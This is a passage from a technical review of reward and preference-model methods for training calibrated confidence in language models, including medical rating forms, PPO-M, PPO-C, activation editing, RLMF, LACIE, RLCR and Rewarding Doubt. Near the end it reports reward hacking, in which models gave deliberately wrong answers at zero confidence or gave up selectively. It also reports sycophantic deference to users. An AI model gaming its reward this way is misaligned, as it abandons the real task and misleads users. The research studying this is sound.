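Most of the gain on hard questions came from training on criteria of any kind. GPT-5.1's drafts raised the score by 16 points, and the physicians' revisions added only 1.7 more, though they added 4.1 on HealthBench overall. On safety and ethics, the model trained on revised criteria did worse than the one trained on drafts. The drafts had some clinical input too, since GPT-5.1 wrote them to fit the physicians' votes. The principles did about as well as the revised criteria on the same questions, which supports the idea that a short list can stand in for thousands of individual reviews.

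None of these scores measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A criterion that requires a caveat only checks whether the answer includes one. A model could satisfy the principle for irreducible uncertainty by adding the same sentence about the limits of remote advice to every answer that involves such uncertainty. Rewarding calibration would require data on how often the model's medical claims are right.

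### When clinicians prefer the less accurate model

In a study of infertility treatment, clinicians' preferences diverged from a measure of accuracy. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. They trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model to imitate an explanation and treatment plan for each patient. They then trained a second version further with GRPO, rewarding it when its decisions matched those in the records.

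The GRPO model was more accurate on average (77.14% against 76.69%). But when reproductive specialists compared three unlabelled plans for each of 100 patients, they chose the imitation model's plan as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% of the time, and the plan based on the original doctor's decisions 22.7% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, the specialists also rated the imitation model higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of its treatment (4.21 against 4.09). They found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy.

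The difference in accuracy behind what Liu and colleagues call an alignment paradox is tiny. Accuracy was averaged over three decisions for each of about 820 test patients, so the GRPO model got roughly 11 more decisions right out of 2,460. It did better at choosing the type of fertility treatment and worse at choosing the drug regimen. The researchers ran no significance test on these figures.

"Accurate" here also means matching what the original doctor did. The specialists liked that doctor's plan least, so they probably wouldn't accept it as the standard of correctness. The paper also notes that several drug regimens may be valid for the same patient. The study therefore doesn't show that clinicians prefer wrong answers.

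The specialists' ratings suggest that clinicians care about the explanation, which the GRPO reward ignored. The researchers think the explanations drifted because the reward did not constrain them. However, the specialists preferred the imitation model's answers even though they found irrelevant or invented content in 18.6% of them, compared with 15.0% of the GRPO model's. A preference model trained on these choices could learn to reward a well-presented explanation even when part of it is made up.

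The reward for drug doses uses an explicit tolerance for error. Doctors usually adjust the starting dose in steps of 25 international units, so a prediction within 25 units of the recorded dose earned full marks, one within 50 earned half, and anything further away earned nothing. This tolerance is easy for clinicians to specify and to check, but it treats overdoses and underdoses alike, even though overstimulating the ovaries can cause a dangerous complication. A clinician who considers an overdose worse would need separate limits for overdoses and underdoses.

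### Lange and colleagues on humility

Some researchers want medical models to be designed to express doubt. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes tests by Maximin Lange of King's College London and his team, in which models responded to patients unlike any they had been validated on as confidently as they did to textbook cases. The article also covers a study by Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who tested 21 language models on 29 cases. The models were often good at naming the final diagnosis but much weaker at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while information was incomplete.

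*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which Lange co-authored, sets out his group's approach, a framework called BODHI. It rates each case on clinical complexity and on the harm a mistake could do. Simple, low-stakes cases get a routine answer. The framework prompts the model to ask for more information when a case is complex, to defer to a person when the stakes are high, and to do both when a case is complex and high-stakes. In one hypothetical example, a system tells a doctor there is a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, and adds that it learned mostly from younger patients.

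The framework includes no preference model and no procedure for collecting labels from clinicians. It aims for calibrated confidence but does not specify a reward that would produce it. It also handles stakes less precisely than a treatment threshold would, because it has the model defer whenever stakes are high, even when the danger comes from waiting.

The group published an engineering version in March 2026. Medical Economics (2026) describes it as a set of modules that developers can add to existing systems, so it differs from a reward that shapes the model during training. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, it raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. These increases suggest that models can often ask good questions but don't do so by default.

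The rates don't show how often the models asked unnecessary questions, or whether their confidence matched their accuracy. A model that questions every patient would do very well on cases with missing information but would ask needless questions in the rest. Lange cautions that the group has tested the framework only on written cases, not in clinics.

### What a labelling form would need to record

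MOOVE records preferences and safety ratings, HealthBench records whether answers meet weighted criteria, and ClinAlign records which kinds of uncertainty a question contains. A rating form for training calibrated models would need to combine these and add separate numbers for the probability that an answer's main claim is right and how serious an error would be, because a choice between answers can't separate the two.

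If clinicians see a confident sentence first, its tone may influence their estimate of whether it is true. The rating form could therefore show the bare claim, without hedges or emphasis, and ask for a probability before revealing the full answers. It should also state who is asking and what care is available, since physicians might otherwise imagine different patients. Each clinician should rate a few cases twice to show how stable their ratings are.

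Consider an invented case. Someone writes that their calf has hurt since a long flight two days ago, and asks whether it is just a strain. Answer A states that it is a muscle strain and recommends rest at home. Answer B states that a strain is likely but a blood clot is possible, asks whether the calf is swollen, and recommends an examination that day. A clinician might fill in the form like this:

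| Question on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that this is a strain that needs no examination, given only the message? | 70% |
| What information is missing, and could a question supply it? | Swelling, earlier clots, how the pain began; yes |
| How much better is correct reassurance than sending the person for an examination? | 1 (saves a visit) |
| How much worse is false reassurance than sending the person for an examination? | 19 (an untreated clot) |
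| Which full answer is better, and by how much? | B, much better |

With a reward of 1 for correct reassurance and a penalty of 19 for wrong reassurance, the risk threshold is 19/(19 + 1), or 95%. At a 70% probability of being correct, reassuring the person has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 19, or −5.0, compared with 0 for an examination. The model should therefore withhold reassurance and ask its question. Suppose the person replies that there is no swelling and that the pain began during a sprint to the gate, and the clinician raises the probability to 97%, above the threshold. The expected score becomes 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 19, or 0.4, so reassurance is the better choice.

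The probability also shows how confident the answer should have been. Answer A states its claim without qualification, which implies 100% confidence, 30 points too high if the true figure is 70%. The graded preference can train a preference model through an ordinal loss, while the probability and the costs add information that the preference omits.

Clinicians' probabilities can be wrong too, and developers can test their calibration on cases where a later scan or diagnosis reveals the truth. Clinicians' judgments of how bad each error would be are harder to check because they involve values. A patient who would lose a day's pay may not regard an unnecessary visit as trivial, so developers might reasonably ask patients as well as clinicians for these judgments.

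The form would also make disagreements easier to interpret. Suppose two more clinicians both put the chance of a harmless strain at 80%, but one sets the harm of false reassurance at 9 and the other at 3. Their thresholds for reassurance are 90% and 75%, so the first would send the person for an examination and the second would reassure them. Their votes alone would suggest that they disagree about the diagnosis, but they differ only about how bad it is to miss a clot.

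## Training experiments that correct the preference model

Few developers have raters' probabilities or measures of how serious each error is, but most have comparisons between answers. Leng and colleagues found that preference models favour high confidence scores on good and bad answers alike. They tried to correct this using only comparisons, and proposed two methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, that don't require knowing which answers are true.

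### Retraining the preference model (PPO-M)

PPO-M corrects the preference model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Leng and colleagues took comparisons from 12 public datasets, about 2,500 from each. Where the data recorded how much better the chosen answer was, they kept only pairs with a large difference.
2. As in their audit, they added the confidence instruction and made two copies of every answer, one with a random high score (7 to 10) and the other with a random low one (0 to 3).
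3. They fine-tuned an existing preference model to score the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence copy for chosen answers, and the reverse for rejected ones.
4. They ran PPO with the retrained preference model on 20,480 prompts. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score.

If R is the preference model's score, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

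−log σ[R(c, high) − R(c, low)] − log σ[R(r, low) − R(r, high)].

Suppose a biased preference model adds one point for high confidence on either answer. The chosen answer then contributes a loss of 0.31 and the rejected answer 1.31, for a total of 1.63. If retraining makes low confidence score one point higher than high confidence on the rejected answer, the total falls to 0.63.

On RewardBench, the retrained Llama preference model ranked the original pairs about as well as before, even though this loss never compares the chosen answer with the rejected one. The model now favoured low confidence on rejected answers, but it favoured high confidence on chosen answers less firmly than before.

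### Adjusting each reward (PPO-C)

PPO-C leaves the preference model alone. When the language model states a confidence score, the training program removes it, has the preference model score the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

reward = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the score of the bare answer, s is the stated confidence rescaled from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, which Leng and colleagues set to 2. Δ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch, the program moves Δ a tenth of the way towards the batch's average.

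With w = 2, the formula simplifies to Δ + 2s(r̂ − Δ), so stated confidence acts like the size of a bet that the answer will beat the average. If Δ is 2, the rewards are as follows.

| Score of the bare answer | 0% confidence | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (above average) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 (below average) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A weight of 2 is the highest safe value. At that weight, a model that states 0% confidence gets the same reward whatever its answer, and with a larger weight it would get more reward for a worse answer.

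### Results on six datasets

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K), science exams (SciQ), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), object counting, and professional subjects from MMLU. To isolate the effect of the correction, they also ran PPO with the same confidence prompts as PPO-M but an uncorrected preference model. The table shows their average results over the six datasets when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

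| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.396 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.401 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected preference model | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.411 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.327 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 0.353 |

The most informative comparison is between PPO-M and the run with the uncorrected preference model, because they differ only in the preference model. The correction lowered ECE by 0.084 for both Llama and Mistral. This is good evidence that a preference model's bias towards high confidence makes a language model overconfident, at least when training prompts include a request for confidence scores.

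The evidence that ordinary PPO harms calibration is weaker than Leng and colleagues suggest. On these direct answers, PPO slightly lowered Llama's average ECE and barely raised Mistral's. PPO clearly harmed calibration only when the preference model scored answers that included stated confidence.

Neither correction made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama's AUROC stayed close to 0.55, and Mistral's fell from 0.540 with ordinary PPO to 0.516 with PPO-M. The lower ECE therefore came mostly from reducing confidence for right and wrong answers alike. Llama was still far too confident on GSM8K after PPO-M. It got only 12% of answers right without written reasoning, and its ECE of 0.84 implies an average stated confidence of about 96%.

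General ability changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama got 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Raising PPO-C's weight from 0.5 to 2 cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.87. Combining the two methods worked worse than using either alone.

The running average was essential to PPO-C. When Leng and colleagues fixed Δ at its starting value, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.225, worse than with ordinary PPO. A likely reason is that answers improve during training, so nearly all of them eventually score above a fixed average and are rewarded for high confidence.

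CDPO adapts PPO-M to DPO by adding the two PPO-M terms to the ordinary DPO loss. The experiment started from a Mistral model already tuned with DPO and compared CDPO with further ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

| Training (Mistral, direct answers) | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 0.395 | 0.553 |
| More ordinary DPO | 0.325 | 0.541 |
| CDPO | 0.264 | 0.609 |

The extra data, without any confidence scores, accounted for more than half of the fall in ECE. But CDPO also raised AUROC, which the PPO versions didn't do reliably. This may be because CDPO trains the language model directly on text containing low scores, whereas PPO can reinforce a low score only if the model produces one. However, the Mistral models in the two experiments also had different starting points.

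### What the corrected rewards encourage

Both methods use the preference model's ratings as a stand-in for correctness. PPO-M favours high confidence in a chosen answer, even if that answer is false, and some of the training data came from conversation and safety datasets, where the chosen answer may only be more polite or more cautious. Leng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing mathematics pairs with small differences, because both answers often reached the same solution and teaching low confidence in the rejected one would be misleading. They also prompted the model to rate its confidence that its answer was "accurate or helpful", so the rating doesn't refer to truth alone.

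PPO-M also trains the preference model only to rank responses. The training pairs contain no confidence scores from 4 to 6, and the loss does not distinguish 7 from 10. As with a choice between hedging and answering directly, the differences in reward therefore set a single probability threshold. The language model earns the most reward by stating high confidence when its answer is likely enough to look like a chosen response, and low confidence otherwise. A middling confidence score is never the best choice, except by accident of how the preference model extrapolates, whereas under a proper scoring rule each probability would have its own best score.

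PPO-C's reward is linear in stated confidence, s, so it can encourage overconfidence. For example, a model might think its answer has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 1, when the average score PPO-C compares it with is 2. The model's expected reward is then 2 + 0.4s, which is highest when it claims 100% confidence.

Comparing every answer with one running average is also a problem because preference models learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so their scores for different prompts need not be comparable. Suppose poems typically score 4 and legal answers 1, and the running average is 2. Training then rewards high confidence in a poor poem that scores 3 and low confidence in a good legal answer that scores 1.5.

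The published results don't show the clustering of confidence at the extremes that these incentives should produce. With PPO-M, the distribution shifted only slightly downwards, and the model's most common score on TruthfulQA moved from 10 to 9. CDPO spread confidence more widely over the scale. Leng and colleagues show no distribution for PPO-C, but its results on CommonsenseQA imply that Llama used some scores between 0% and 100%. If it had stated only 0% or 100%, an ECE of 0.046 with 77% accuracy would have required an AUROC of at least 0.90, but its AUROC was 0.58.

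The models probably did not reach the policy with the highest reward, because training was too short and the penalty for drifting from the original model was too strong. The good ECE figures therefore partly depend on stopping early. A developer who trained for longer could get worse calibration from the same reward.

A corrected preference model also can't remove overconfidence that has other causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites imitation of how people express certainty as a possible cause, alongside the reward bias.

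### Removing the hedging direction

PPO-M and PPO-C work with numerical confidence scores, but the preference models that Fein and colleagues audited also penalised hedging phrases. To correct this without retraining, Fein and colleagues edit the preference model's activations, the list of numbers it computes just before the final score.

They ran pairs of answers through the preference model that differed only in whether they began with a hedge. Subtracting the average activations for direct answers from those for hedged ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gave a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that component from the activations h of every new answer:

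h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, this removes the whole component. In a simplified example, the activations have two parts, hedging and quality, and the score is quality minus 1.5 times hedging. A direct answer with activations (0, 2) scores 2, and its hedged version, with (2, 2), scores −1. Setting the hedging component to zero makes both score 2.

The table shows the effect on Skywork Llama 8B, the strongest of the five preference models.

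| Test set | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly: before | After | Hedged correct answer beats a direct wrong one: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 60.2% | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| MMLU | 2.4% | 47.1% | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| PlausibleQA | 8.3% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 81.1% |
| BigBench | 10.0% | 55.7% | 43.0% | 66.5% |

After the edit, the preference models favoured hedges roughly where they belonged. If the edit had only removed the penalty for hedging, they would have become indifferent to hedges. On questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, all five models usually favoured the direct version of the correct answer. On questions they had got wrong, they usually favoured the hedged version in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set. Fein and colleagues say this held for every model, but on GSM8K, Skywork Qwen 8B still favoured direct answers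 60.8% of the time, and Skywork Llama 8B was close to even. The large penalty for hedging had apparently hidden some useful information about the models' own uncertainty.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the edit, and no preference model lost more than about two points. The edit changed which answer won in 257 cases, and GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as expressing more uncertainty than the old ones (3.3 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 10). These ratings matter because the researchers had used a single hedging phrase both to find the direction and to test it on the main datasets. The edit can also compress the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 20.2 to 5.2, so a developer would need to retune the penalty for drift during reinforcement learning.

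The same approach was less reliable for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. Removing those directions completely raised the correlation between preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B, whose labels were already informative. Removing half of each component left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. A developer therefore needs some answers of known correctness to choose α, although the edit requires no retraining.

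The method failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreeing with the user's suggested answer, then measured how often the preference model abandoned a correct answer for a user's wrong one (the harmful rate) and how often a user's correct suggestion corrected its mistake (the helpful rate). For the AllenAI model on MMLU, the harmful rate fell from 50% to 36%, but the helpful rate fell from 83% to 37%. On GSM8K, the harmful rate rose from 76% to 89%. Agreement is harder to remove because a user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, and removing a single direction evidently can't stop the model from deferring to wrong suggestions without also making it ignore useful ones.

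Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model on the edited scores. Their results show a better incentive, but it is still unknown whether that incentive would make a language model hedge appropriately.

### RLMF and a model's judgement of itself

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) starts from the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, describe it as refining the ranking of answers during preference optimisation, but it uses no human comparisons and no preference model. It mainly aims to make stated confidence match internal confidence. Like Liu and Cohan, the researchers estimate internal confidence from the consistency of repeated answers, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is counted as certain.

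The model writes a confidence score after each sentence. A sentence counts as faithful if its score is close enough to the internal confidence, and F is the share of faithful sentences. The model then predicts this share, and the accuracy of its prediction is

Z = 1 − (F predicted − F actual)².

RLMF trains with GRPO but doesn't divide by the group's spread. If an answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, RLMF multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. It leaves below-average rewards unchanged. RLMF adds other rewards separately, including those for correctness and for calibration against known answers.

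For example, suppose three of an answer's four sentences are faithful, so F is 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.20 above average. If the model predicts 0.95, Z is 0.96 and that excess becomes 0.39. If it predicts 0.25, which is badly wrong, Z is 0.75 and the excess is only slightly lower, at 0.35.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness measure is 1 when stated and internal confidence match perfectly. Their Brier score compares accuracy with internal confidence, not stated confidence.

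| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same rewards without the factor | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B, same rewards without the factor | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Qwen scored 0.83 with RLMF and 0.51 with standard reinforcement learning, which is the headline gain of 63%. The gap was small on PopQA itself (0.75 against 0.85) and much larger on unfamiliar data, so RLMF mostly helped Qwen apply what it had learned to new data. Llama gained 9%, and its Brier score was worse than without the factor.

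It is unclear how much of this comes from self-judgement. When the model's predictions are reasonably accurate, the factor 1 + Z is close to 2, so RLMF roughly doubles the weight on above-average faithfulness. The main comparison removes this factor, which changes both the total weight and the reward for self-knowledge. Replacing the factor with a constant 1.9 would separate the two effects.

In RLMF, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer and replaces each score with a suitable hedge, so a developer can change the style without repeating the training. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen after rewriting. Human judges, using criteria such as naturalness and helpfulness, preferred the rewritten answers in about 96% of comparisons with an earlier method that imitates hedged sentences.

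### Training hedged prose with a listener

Users judge a model's confidence from its tone and detail as well as its hedges. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained all three together by simulating a listener who doesn't know the answer.

Mistral-7B gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another copy of the model, acting as the listener, then decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers deleted the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to rely on how confident the rest sounded. Comparing the listener's decision with the known answer gave a preference order:

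right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted.

The researchers turned this ranking into about 14,000 preference pairs and trained the model on them with DPO. These pairs reward confident wording only when the answer is right, unlike ordinary preference data.

The order also implies that an answer should sound convincing only if its probability of being right is above a threshold. Suppose both best outcomes score 1, the worst scores 0, and a right answer that the listener rejects scores b. If the answer has probability p of being right, sounding convincing scores p on average, and sounding doubtful scores pb + (1 − p). Sounding convincing scores higher when p is above 1/(2 − b), which is 67% if b is 0.5 and above 50% for any b between 0 and 1. DPO uses only the order, however, so the researchers couldn't set the threshold precisely.

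With the simulated listener, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. Training Mistral on correctness alone, without the listener, reached only 0.58. In a test with five human annotators, who judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, the effect was large:

| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 |
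| After listener training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 |

This is better evidence than a calibration score, because it shows people making fewer mistakes. But the test was small, and some of the wrong answers people rejected may have been abstentions. Abstention rose from 1% to 25% on the automated test, although the training data contained no examples of it. The original model was less accurate on the questions the trained model declined to answer, so at least some of the abstentions were well placed.

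The training also led the model to sometimes emphasise how obvious an answer was, as when it justified one with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The listener only accepts or rejects answers, so the training doesn't penalise rudeness itself.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the listener's yes or no with a forecast. A model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer. For example, if the paragraph leads the reader to give the right diagnosis a 60% chance, the reward is −0.51. If it confidently names another condition and the reader gives the right one only a 5% chance, the reward is −3.0.

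Using the logarithmic score to rate a model's confidence in its own answer can encourage the model to make deliberate errors, but that strategy fails here. A paragraph that states an absurd answer and expresses no confidence in it tells the reader almost nothing, so the reader still assigns a low probability to the right answer. The reward therefore encourages the model both to give useful information and to express doubt honestly.

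Before this training, the model needs some ability to express doubt. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs for each request and had another model summarise them, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% another, the summary would reflect those proportions. They trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the summaries and then applied the reward. In both human and automated tests, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training.

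Their definition makes calibration depend on the reader as well as the text. If one person takes "fairly sure" to mean 70% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same paragraph can't be calibrated for both. Stating confidence as a number avoids much of this problem, and *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach one to each sentence of a long answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) proposes making the claim itself less specific. A model that is unsure whether someone was born in 1847 could write "in the 1840s", which is more likely to be true and needs no hedge.

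Both LACIE and the forecasting reward require questions with known answers, unlike PPO-M and PPO-C. But LACIE produces preference pairs, so a developer could use them to retrain a preference model and then apply that model to requests with no known answer. This would extend PPO-M's correction from confidence scores to hedged prose, using pairs based on correctness instead of popularity. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only the language model.

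## Training experiments that score confidence against checked answers

When an answer key exists, a training program can compare stated confidence with correctness, without a preference model. Most of these experiments use trivia, mathematics or questions about supplied paragraphs, because a program can check their short answers.

### RLCR and questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward derived earlier, one point for a right answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, before any preference tuning, and trained it on 20,000 altered HotpotQA questions. Each original question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Each altered question has eight paragraphs, which include both relevant paragraphs in a third of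 cases, one in another third and neither in the rest. The model therefore has to detect whether the evidence is present. It writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on correctness alone and estimated its confidence in several ways. They asked it for a number, averaged the probabilities of its answer's tokens, fitted a linear probe to its internal activity, and trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether each answer was right, using either of two losses. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are six tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

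| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, classifier with logarithmic loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
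| Same, classifier with Brier loss | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Same, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness alone had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, both equal to its share of wrong answers. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. The trained model's ECE was lower than the untrained model's only because it got more answers right. On the unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This training used no human comparisons and no preference model, so RLHF can't be the only source of overconfidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that ECE on unfamiliar tasks rose in all three models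 they trained on mathematics, from 0.49 to 0.50, 0.34 to 0.48 and 0.44 to 0.53.

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Its Brier score was less impressive. RLCR scored 0.21, while a forecaster who always stated the model's average accuracy would have scored 0.235, so most of the gain came from getting the overall level of confidence right. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR more than halved the ECE of ordinary training, but confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points, which is large. When the model gave different answers to the same question on different attempts at these tasks, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

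The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its output.

Damani and colleagues found similar results when they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it. However, the separate classifiers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

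### Rewarding Doubt and fixed answers

A logarithmic score can reward deliberate errors if it covers both the answer and the confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Rewarding Doubt*. Llama-3-8B answers a question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and that answer stays fixed while the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Only the rating earns a reward, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Before rescaling, a rating of 8 earns ln 0.8, or −0.22, if the answer is right and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it is wrong. Like Wu and colleagues, the researchers limit the score at both ends of the scale.

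| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated confidence | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

PPO-M and PPO-C, the two corrections that rely on preference comparisons, didn't help overall. PPO-M had a slightly lower ECE than the untrained model but also a lower AUROC and accuracy, and PPO-C was worse on all three. The comparison with Rewarding Doubt is somewhat unfair, because Leng and colleagues designed PPO-M and PPO-C for general requests, while Rewarding Doubt trained on trivia. Even so, the difference in AUROC is so large that Rewarding Doubt's use of checked answers probably explains much of it.

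Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### Which rewards models exploit

Tan and colleagues tested what happens when training changes a model's answers as well as its confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets with a range of rewards. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, the model got at most 0.03% of questions right on any dataset. It had learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns the maximum reward under either score.

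Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems from two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on three difficulty levels of a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
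| Correctness minus Brier score | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the weight on the Brier score reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The model evidently gave up selectively. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user would regard as an abstention and might welcome. In theory, giving up earns a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50% under the doubled Brier score, or below about 65% under the full logarithmic score.

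The models didn't follow those thresholds closely. With either reward, the model gave up on almost every DeepMath problem, including easy ones that it could have solved more than half the time. On hard BigMath problems it mostly kept trying, although its chance of success averaged about a third. The theory therefore identifies which rewards can be exploited but doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit them.

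Tan and colleagues say that the safe rewards gave largely similar accuracy to rewarding correctness alone. The Brier-log hybrid was an exception on DeepMath, where its accuracy was about 13 points lower on hard problems and 20 points lower on easy ones. The hybrid always rewards a right answer more than a wrong one, but the difference is small at low confidence. At 30% confidence it is 0.36 points, compared with 1 point under the correctness reward. A model that is often unsure therefore gets much less extra reward for solving a problem.

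The reward also affected whether models were overconfident or underconfident. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. A reward called Overconfidence-1000, which penalises overclaiming only lightly, produced slightly less overconfident ones. It is strictly proper, so reporting confidence honestly maximises the expected reward, but the penalty was evidently too weak for training to make the models fully honest. The plain Brier reward and the hybrid gave good calibration on BigMath. This ranking roughly held across the other models and datasets, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often broke the required answer format.

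### Whether calibration costs accuracy

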